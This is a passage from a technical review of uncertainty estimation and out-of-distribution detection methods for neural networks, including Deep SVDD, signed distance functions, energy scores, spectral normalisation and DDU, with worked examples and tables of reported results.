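Face recognition systems often use a margin between angles. The network scales each feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1, so a logit depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. During training, the correct class gets the logit $s\cos(\theta_y + m)$ instead of $s\cos\theta_y$, where $s$ is a fixed scale and $m$ is the margin. If two class vectors are 90 degrees apart and $m$ is 30 degrees, the correct class has the higher logit for an example between them only if the example is within 30 degrees of that class's vector. Without the margin, the example would only need to be within 45 degrees.

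A margin constraint packs each class more tightly in feature space, but it doesn't limit how much the extractor stretches or shrinks the distance between two inputs. Scaling the features to length 1 also discards their size, which often carries information about how familiar the input is.

### Far from the boundary, far from the data

Even a perfect class margin does not make a classifier distance-aware. In the earlier plane example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ separates the two classes by the widest possible margin, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and equals the distance to the boundary. It therefore meets every condition that the methods above try to approximate.

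| Point | Distance to the boundary | Distance to the nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1000)$ | 1 | 1,000 |
| $(1000, 0)$ | 1,000 | 999 |

A confidence based on this margin therefore fails far from the data, just as softmax confidence does. Brau and colleagues make the related point that a robustness guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an input, the guarantee means it is also confidently wrong about every input nearby.

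Liu and colleagues show the same failure on the two moons dataset. They trained a six-layer residual network with spectral normalisation but kept an ordinary output layer. The features improved, but confidence stayed high far from both crescents until they also replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process. A class margin can therefore replace at most the penalty's upper limit on steepness, and the output layer must still measure distance from the data.

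### A closed boundary can collapse

A closed boundary surrounds the familiar data, so distance from it does say something about novelty. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced the best-known neural version, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). The network learns to place the features of familiar examples inside a small sphere. One form of the objective adjusts the sphere's radius $R$ and lets some examples fall outside:

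$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \lVert h(x_i) - c \rVert^2 - R^2\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\nu$ controls the share of them left outside. A simpler form drops the radius and minimises the average of $\lVert h(x_i) - c\rVert^2$. Both versions also include weight decay. At test time, the squared distance from $c$ is the anomaly score.

DUQ's kernels are similar, since each one is highest at a centroid and falls off in all directions. But DUQ has several classes, and its classification loss rises if they all move to the same place. Deep SVDD has only familiar data and one centre, and the easiest way to bring every example to the centre is to send all inputs there. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that it is an optimal solution if training can move the centre freely, because setting all the weights to zero then gives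 zero loss. A layer with a bias term, a constant added to its output, allows the same solution even with a fixed centre. They therefore fix the centre $c$ at the average output of the untrained network and leave out all bias terms.

These precautions exclude a constant function but not feature collapse. As an illustration, let the familiar inputs lie around $(1, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and use the extractor $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with the centre at 1. The average loss is

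$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.01\,w_1^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2.$$

The Deep SVDD loss is lowest at $w_1 \approx 0.99$ and $w_2 = 0$. The extractor then does not use $x_2$, so the point $(1, 1000)$ gets an anomaly score of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the average for familiar inputs. Minimising this loss therefore removes the sensitivity that DUQ's two-sided penalty is meant to preserve.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls protection against this collapse a recurring question. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) objects that leaving out bias terms can make the features worse. One of its two remedies also trains the network on several made-up classification tasks with random labels, so the features have to differ between examples. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the centre comes from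 an untrained network and the radius from a quantile of the distances, so neither is an optimal solution of the stated problem.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) proposes a more principled remedy based on a reversible network that changes volumes by the same factor everywhere. Training it to give the familiar data a high density, with a standard normal distribution on the features, amounts to minimising

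$$\tfrac12 \lVert h(x) \rVert^2 - \log\lvert \det J \rvert$$

on average, where $\det J$ is the determinant of the Jacobian, the factor by which volumes change. The squared length is Deep SVDD's loss with the centre at zero. The logarithm prevents collapse, since the loss goes to infinity if the network flattens any direction while leaving the others unchanged.

In a linear example with a separate scale for each of the two coordinates, the best scale for $x_2$ is 1 divided by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, $x_2 = 1000$ maps to 10,000 in feature space. This network is therefore most sensitive in the directions where the familiar data vary least. A classifier trained only on labels does not tend to develop this sensitivity. However, the network must be reversible, which has the drawbacks for images already described.

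### Learning a signed distance

A closed boundary can also lie in the input space, where no extractor can collapse it. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output the distance to the edge of the familiar region, positive inside and negative outside. If the familiar region is the interval from $-1$ to 1, the signed distance is $1 - |x|$, which is 1 in the middle, 0 at the edges and $-2$ at $x = 3$.

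The network has no distances to learn from. Instead it classifies familiar examples, with $y = 1$, against generated ones, with $y = -1$, under the loss

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; m - y f(x)\big) - y f(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hinge term and $m$ is a small margin. The last term is the objective of a Wasserstein critic, and the hinge term adds to the loss whenever an example is on the wrong side of zero or within $m$ of it. Béthune and colleagues prove that the minimiser equals the signed distance plus $m$, provided that the generated examples fill the rest of a bounded input space and leave a gap of $2m$ around the familiar region.

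This boundary loss can't replace a smoothness constraint, because it needs one for the same reason that a Wasserstein critic does.

Filling the whole space of images with random examples is impossible in practice, so the method generates examples near the current boundary:

1. Draw a random point from the input space, such as an image of random pixels.
2. Use the network's score and gradient to estimate where the boundary is, as in the margin formula of Elsayed and colleagues.
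3. Move the point a random part of the way there, in up to about 16 small steps.
4. Train the network on these points and the familiar data, then repeat with new points.

In the interval example, a point at $x = 3$ has a score of $-2$ and a gradient of $-1$, so a full step takes it to the edge at 1.

On the plane, the resulting signed distance reflects how far a point is from the familiar data, which class margins don't. If the familiar data fill two discs of radius 0.5 around $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the signed distance is 0.5 at each centre, $-0.5$ at the empty midpoint and $-999.5$ at $(1, 1000)$. It doesn't identify the class, so a classifier would need it in addition to its class outputs.

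Béthune and colleagues tested detection on images by treating each class of a dataset in turn as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. They also ran the method on 19 tabular datasets, such as medical records and network traffic. They took the other methods' image results from Ruff and colleagues. The one-class SVM is an older kernel method, and an isolation forest scores a point by how quickly random splits separate it from the rest.

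| Method | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Average rank among 15 methods, tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | 0.955 | 0.574 | 7.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 | 11.2 |
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | 0.648 | 7.5 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | 0.554 | 4.5 |

The signed distance worked well on digits and moderately well on tables, but on CIFAR-10 it was not far above chance. When the network was trained on photographs of cats and had to flag dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute such failures to measuring distance between pixel values, which is the problem a feature extractor is meant to solve. Learning the signed distance between feature vectors instead might be more meaningful, but feature collapse could then return.

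The method does offer a guarantee that gradient penalties lack. An attacker who changes an image by a distance of at most $r$ can change its score by at most $r$. In the worst case, the score of every familiar image falls by $r$ and the score of every unfamiliar image rises by $r$, so the AUROC after that shift is a lower limit on the AUROC under attack. For changes of up to 36/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Béthune and colleagues guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.784 on MNIST and 0.384 (worse than chance) on CIFAR-10.

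### Gaps between scores

A score gap uses examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Weitang Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed SNGP, proposed the energy version in a 2020 paper, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

so it is low when at least one logit is large. SNGP's uncertainty score depends on the same sum, so on the same logits the two scores rank inputs identically. To the classification loss, the energy method adds

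$$\max\big(0,\; E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}})\big)^2.$$

With $m_{\text{in}} = -10$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -3$, a familiar image with logits 8, 1 and 0, whose energy is about $-8$, adds 4 to the loss. An unfamiliar image with logits 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of $-4.07$ and adds 1.14. Training can widen the gap between the two energies by adding the same positive number to all of the familiar image's logits, which lowers its energy without changing its softmax probabilities.

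On CIFAR-10, Weitang Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet using a huge collection of miscellaneous small photographs as the unfamiliar examples. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network accepted about 33% of unfamiliar ones before fine-tuning and about 3% afterwards, averaged over six test datasets. Its classification error stayed close to 5%. A network trained with outlier exposure, an older method that uses the same photographs but teaches the network to give all classes equal probability on them, accepted about 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on unfamiliar examples, and a smaller part came from the margin.

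The choice of unfamiliar training examples matters. On the plane, a classifier with logits $1.5x_1$ and $-1.5x_1$ has an energy of $-1.55$ at both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$. If the unfamiliar examples have familiar values of $x_1$ and large values of $x_2$, the network can satisfy the loss only by responding to $x_2$, so the extractor must keep $x_2$. If they differ from the familiar data only in some other input, the extractor can still discard $x_2$. A gradient penalty needs no such examples, though choosing its weight well may require them. Béthune and colleagues avoid borrowed outliers because, they argue, data from another source biases the detector.

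Virtual outlier synthesis, which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the need for unfamiliar images. It fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, draws new vectors from these Gaussians and keeps only the least likely ones. The network then learns to separate the energies of these artificial outliers from those of the familiar data.

Its weakness is that the outliers exist only as features, with no images behind them, so they provide no training signal about which differences between images the extractor should preserve. They can tighten the boundary around a good representation, but they don't repair a collapsed one. For example, if the extractor outputs only $x_1$, the method may learn to flag feature values of 3 or $-3$, but it will still treat the input $(1, 1000)$ as familiar because its feature value is 1.

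### Comparisons with gradient penalties

A fair test would train the same DUQ network with its gradient penalty, with a margin or boundary loss, and with neither, and measure accuracy, detection and the number of failed runs. None of the experiments above does this. Elsayed and colleagues used cross-entropy and an ordinary hinge loss as their main baselines, Tsuzuku and colleagues used constraints on the weights, and Béthune and colleagues compared complete anomaly detectors. The two recent papers on one-class learning, from 2025 and 2026, address collapse in Deep SVDD, not in classifiers with a gradient penalty. The evidence that the margin loss has a lower training overhead also comes from comparing different networks on different hardware.

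The most informative test of whether a boundary loss can replace a smoothness constraint used two-dimensional toy data. Béthune and colleagues trained both their constrained network and an ordinary one to separate familiar points from generated ones, using cross-entropy for the ordinary network. After 10,000 steps, the ordinary network's steepest slope at a training point was between 27 and 1,421, depending on the dataset, and it had trouble learning a meaningful boundary. Its scores soon exceeded 1,000 in magnitude, so they no longer corresponded to distances. The constrained network's scores stayed close to the true signed distance. Because the two networks also had different losses, the test doesn't fully isolate the constraint's effect, but it suggests that a boundary loss gives a usable distance only if the slope is also limited.

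## Is the regulariser what makes the difference?

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the regulariser makes only part of the difference. When researchers removed spectral normalisation and kept the rest of a method, detection of unfamiliar images usually became slightly worse and sometimes did not change. The architecture, the uncertainty score and the pretraining often mattered more. Nearly all of this evidence concerns spectral normalisation. The most direct control for the gradient penalty is still DUQ's own runs without it.

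### DDU with its parts removed

DDU's results could come from its residual connections, its spectral normalisation or its score, which is based on feature density. To separate these, Mukhoti and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets without spectral normalisation, and VGG-16 networks, which have no residual connections, with and without spectral normalisation. They scored every network by both softmax entropy and feature density. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

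| Network | Spectral normalisation | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | no | softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Wide ResNet | no | feature density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Wide ResNet | yes | softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Wide ResNet | yes | feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| VGG-16 | no | softmax entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
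| VGG-16 | no | feature density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16 | yes | softmax entropy | 0.875 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| VGG-16 | yes | feature density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

On SVHN, the Wide ResNet's AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.979. About half of that gain came from the density score and the other half from spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which look more like the training images, spectral normalisation added less than 0.005, about a fifth of the total gain. Even these small gains are unlikely to be chance, because the results varied so little between runs. Accuracy was 96.0% with or without spectral normalisation. However, DDU's residual networks also average pixels when they downsample and use leaky ReLUs. If the unnormalised networks lacked those changes, some of the gain attributed to spectral normalisation is due to them.

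With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the pattern was less consistent. Spectral normalisation made no difference to the density score on SVHN (0.875 with and without it) but raised it from 0.781 to 0.831 on Tiny ImageNet. Without spectral normalisation, feature density did worse on Tiny ImageNet than softmax entropy, which reached 0.815. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a density score sometimes needs a regularised extractor.

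How the score is computed can matter far more than the constraint. DDU fits a separate covariance matrix to the features of each class, whereas an older method uses one matrix for all classes. On the same type of Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, separate matrices gave an AUROC of 0.913 for detecting CIFAR-100, compared with 0.829 for the shared matrix. This difference is about twenty times the effect of spectral normalisation on the same pair of datasets. The shared matrix did slightly better at detecting SVHN (0.984 against 0.979).

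Mukhoti and colleagues also kept SNGP's feature extractor and replaced its Gaussian-process score with DDU's density. The AUROC rose from 0.940 to 0.965 on SVHN and fell from 0.911 to 0.900 on CIFAR-100. So even when the extractor is built the same way, changing the score can improve detection of some unfamiliar images and worsen detection of others.

### How much do residual connections explain?

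The gap between the Wide ResNet and the VGG-16 is much larger than the effect of spectral normalisation. Without spectral normalisation, feature density had an AUROC of 0.961 on SVHN with the Wide ResNet and 0.893 with the VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may contribute, because they already make a network sensitive to changes in its input. On the VGG-16, spectral normalisation changed the density AUROC by at most 0.004. The theory predicts roughly this, since spectral normalisation relies on residual connections to keep inputs apart.

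At least part of the gap, however, comes from the VGG-16 being a weaker network in general. It was about two percentage points less accurate, and it was also worse by 0.086 on SVHN when scored by softmax entropy, which does not measure distance between features.

Two of their other experiments are more consistent with feature collapse. In one, the familiar images were clear and ambiguous digits, and the unfamiliar ones were clothing. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84 with all three networks. Feature density had 0.714 with LeNet, a small older network, 0.890 with a VGG-16 and 0.999 with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. In the other, the training set was ImageNet and the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O. Softmax entropy was near chance on every network, while feature density reached 0.517 on a VGG-16 and 0.632 on a Wide ResNet. In both experiments, the choice of network matters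 only when the score uses the features. But both compare a plain network with one that has residual connections and spectral normalisation together, so they don't show which of the two is responsible.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, ran a cleaner test. They trained three versions of the same residual network: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. They tried two uncertainty methods on each version, DUE and the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN). NatPN fits a density to the features using a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Where the density is high, NatPN calculates uncertainty as if the training data contained many similar examples. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100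 and Camelyon, a set of medical images, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The researchers began with toy data much like the earlier plane example, with two clusters that differ only in their first coordinate. A network without residual connections collapsed the second coordinate, and adding them prevented most of the collapse. Spectral normalisation with a strict limit changed the features further, but as the researchers relaxed the limit, the network behaved increasingly like an ordinary residual one. They conclude that most of the protection against collapse comes from the residual connections.

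On images, spectral normalisation improved detection on the simpler datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, though not for every set of unfamiliar images. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. The limits that did best on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. As with the other image networks, these are too loose to guarantee that the extractor keeps inputs apart. The experiment therefore tests spectral normalisation as researchers use it, and a network guaranteed to be bi-Lipschitz might behave differently.

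### When keeping more information hurts

Charpentier and colleagues also measured accuracy on images that had shifted but still belonged to a known class, such as slightly corrupted photographs, and found that spectral normalisation lowered it. Their clearest case is a network trained on grey digits and tested on coloured ones, made by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. The constraint makes the features respond to colour, which is irrelevant to the digit, and accuracy on the coloured digits falls.

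This is the earlier trade-off over irrelevant inputs, now observed in trained networks. The experiment also used coloured digits both as shifted images that the network should classify correctly and as one of the unfamiliar datasets that it should flag. Features that respond to colour help the network flag these digits but can hurt its ability to classify them. Whether the constraint is an improvement therefore depends on whether the user wants coloured digits to be classified or flagged.

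A reconstruction loss is another way to keep information in the features. It adds a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the input from the features, and penalises the squared error of the rebuilt image. Unlike a gradient penalty, it does not depend on how far the features move when the input moves. Charpentier and colleagues found that with this loss, the features still collapsed to a single dimension on the toy data. Results improved slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR, where the rebuilt images had lost much of their detail.

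A reconstruction loss can fail, probably because it keeps whatever varies a lot among familiar inputs, while an unfamiliar input may differ in something that hardly varies among them. Suppose the second coordinate of the familiar data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A decoder that always outputs 0 for this coordinate has an average squared error of only 0.01, so storing the coordinate in the features reduces the loss very little. The decoder would reconstruct a point with $x_2 = 1000$ terribly, but no such point occurs in training.

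### Pretraining and the density estimator

Pretraining had a much larger effect than any of these constraints. In another experiment, Charpentier and colleagues used a ResNet-50, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, and varied the extractor's pretraining before attaching the uncertainty method. They took the ImageNet weights from a public library and did not use spectral normalisation. The AUROCs are averages over five unfamiliar datasets.

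| Pretraining | DUE, accuracy | DUE, AUROC | NatPN, accuracy | NatPN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 0.800 | 78.5% | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.817 | 76.3% | 0.769 |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 0.902 | 84.2% | 0.891 |

Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet pretraining raised DUE's average AUROC by 0.085 and its accuracy by six percentage points. The constraints discussed above, by contrast, made features keep more of the input at the risk of lower accuracy. With ImageNet pretraining, DUE's AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.922 on SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.973 on Camelyon, but fell from 0.746 to 0.722 on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. One of the five datasets was so easy that nearly every version detected it perfectly, which inflates all the averages.

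It is not obvious why pretraining helps. A network trained on ImageNet has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, so its features probably retain differences that it would not need for sorting small images into a hundred classes. Pretraining may also have made many of the "unfamiliar" images more familiar to it. The result fits what Yang and colleagues found with general-purpose features on images from another domain. Charpentier and colleagues did not combine ImageNet pretraining with spectral normalisation, so the constraint might still improve a pretrained network.

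They also fine-tuned more recent architectures from ImageNet weights. Swin, a transformer with 28 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.899 with DUE and 0.902 with NatPN, about the same as the ResNet-50, and its accuracy was roughly four percentage points higher. On the easy dataset, its AUROC with DUE was 0.975, slightly below the perfect score of the convolutional networks. These models are small by current standards, but the results show that a transformer without spectral normalisation can support both methods reasonably well.

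NatPN's results depended heavily on its density estimator, and also on whether the extractor was trained together with the flow. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 0.510, barely above chance, with a simple normalising flow and 0.729 with a more flexible one. On SVHN, it scored 0.440 with the pretrained extractor frozen and 0.650 with joint training, whereas DUE scored about 0.81 either way. Each change repaired much of the problem without any smoothness constraint, so the low scores alone don't show that feature collapse was the cause.

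### Detecting novelty and predicting errors

A method that detects unfamiliar images well may still be poor at identifying wrong predictions. Postels and colleagues measured both abilities. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied fifteen kinds of corruption to the test images, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. They then computed how often a wrong prediction got a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. This is also an AUROC, but it compares wrong predictions with correct ones instead of unfamiliar images with familiar ones.

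The comparison included DUQ, SNGP and DDU, as well as methods that try to keep features informative without limiting distances. MIR uses a reconstruction loss. DCU uses contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image and to tell different images apart. The baselines were softmax entropy, an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with different random units switched off. The last two columns of the table show how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images.

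| Method | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Detection, SVHN | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
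| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.921 |

DCU separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, yet it predicted errors hardly better than softmax entropy. Of the methods with a distance constraint, only SNGP beat softmax entropy at predicting errors on both datasets. SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, so the constraint can't explain why SNGP did so much better.

Postels and colleagues attribute the difference to the uncertainty score instead. SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predicted probabilities, while DDU's feature density doesn't depend on the prediction. An image of a cat that looks like a dog can have ordinary features and still be easy to misclassify. This is a fair criticism of feature density as a general measure of uncertainty, but somewhat unfair to DDU as a whole, which uses density only to detect novel inputs.

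DDU's poor detection results are harder to explain. Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.948 on SVHN for DDU with a ResNet-50, while Postels and colleagues reported 0.663. Postels and colleagues used much less accurate networks, at 88% compared with 95%, and the two groups also chose their settings differently. The AUROC gap of almost 0.3 for the same method and type of network is far larger than any effect of the regulariser in the controlled comparisons.

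DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100 in these experiments either. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the class centroids, which become noisy with a hundred classes and few images in each, rather than to the gradient penalty.

### Does a stronger constraint give better uncertainty?

If the constraint were responsible for good uncertainty estimates, tightening it should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on MNIST, using digits rotated by up to 180 degrees as the shifted data. For each method, they varied the strength of the regulariser and measured how well the uncertainty estimates ranked predictions by reliability.

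For DUQ, the correlation between penalty weight and this measure was −0.83, so a heavier penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates. For MIR's reconstruction loss, the rank correlation was 0.96, which agrees with the benefit Charpentier and colleagues found on MNIST. The relation was weaker for SNGP and DDU. Further tests on FashionMNIST and on detecting unfamiliar images gave similar results. Postels and colleagues suspect that the cause is the underlying distance, since the straight-line distance between two images' pixels means little.

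The test's result for spectral normalisation may be due to the architecture. The network was a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers, a type that usually has no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation could not have kept inputs apart at any strength. The result for DUQ doesn't have this problem, because a gradient penalty works with any architecture. That result also fits DUQ's results on FashionMNIST, where large penalty weights made it worse at detecting digits.

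The constraints also slowed training. On one graphics card, training a ResNet-50 took 1.14 milliseconds per image with softmax, 2.26 with DDU, 2.47 with SNGP and 3.68 with DUQ. Spectral normalisation thus roughly doubled the training time, but it added about 3% in the DUE paper, so the overhead depends a good deal on the implementation and the network.

### Labelling every pixel

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifying small images. Postels and colleagues also tried semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to each pixel. They trained on clear street scenes, then tested on artificially corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, with the sun gradually setting and the rain becoming heavier. DUQ did not converge on this task.

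All the other methods segmented the normal scenes about equally well, so scaling them up did not break their predictions. The quality of their uncertainty estimates differed much more. On corrupted photographs, the AUROC for predicting which pixels were misclassified was 0.846 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.815 for softmax entropy and 0.731 for DDU. In the simulator, DDU fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, while softmax entropy reached 0.854 and an ensemble 0.863.

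Postels and colleagues write that SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, consistently beat the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. But on the more realistic shift, in the simulator, SNGP was marginally behind, at 0.853. Postels and colleagues did not run SNGP without spectral normalisation on this task, so it's unclear whether that constraint helped on the corrupted photographs.

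### Reading an earlier layer

An earlier layer may still contain information that the last layer has discarded. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) leave a trained classifier unchanged and fit the uncertainty model to the output of an intermediate layer, which they choose by measuring neural collapse.

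In neural collapse, each class's features shrink towards a single point. This begins late in training, when the network already classifies almost every training example correctly but the loss is still falling. The class means also spread out until they are equally long and equally far apart. The output layer's weights line up with those means, so the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. Earlier layers can show the same pattern more weakly.

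To pick a layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss go through the following steps:

1. For each layer, divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed.
2. Measure how accurately the layer classifies validation images by the nearest class mean.
3. Choose the most accurate layer that hasn't collapsed, and include its neighbour if the ratio is close to the cutoff.
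4. Compress the layer's output and fit a distance-aware model to it, such as a Gaussian process or DDU's Gaussians.

Suppose a layer has one feature and two equally common classes whose means are −1 and 1. The variance between the classes is 1. If the variance within each class is 0.1, the ratio is $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$ and the layer has collapsed. If it is 0.5, the ratio is $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$ and the layer passes, but its features separate the classes less accurately. If the features are normally distributed, choosing the class with the nearest mean is correct 99.9% of the time in the collapsed layer and 92% of the time in the other. This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy if the original output layer still makes the predictions.

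Both measures use only familiar data, so they don't show whether the layer kept the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. Variation within a class suggests only that the layer kept some information. If the one feature in the example is $x_1$, the layer passes with a ratio of 0.33 although it ignores $x_2$, and the point $(1, 1000)$ still looks like a typical member of the second class.

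Jimenez and Katzfuss report that the method matches or exceeds single-pass methods that require retraining with a constraint. They report that using features from an earlier layer of a VGG-16 works as well as using a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. DDU's density score had done poorly on a VGG-16, but it used only the last layer's features. If the result holds more widely, a network can support good uncertainty estimates without residual connections or any smoothness constraint during training, as long as the uncertainty model uses features from before the network has discarded too much information.
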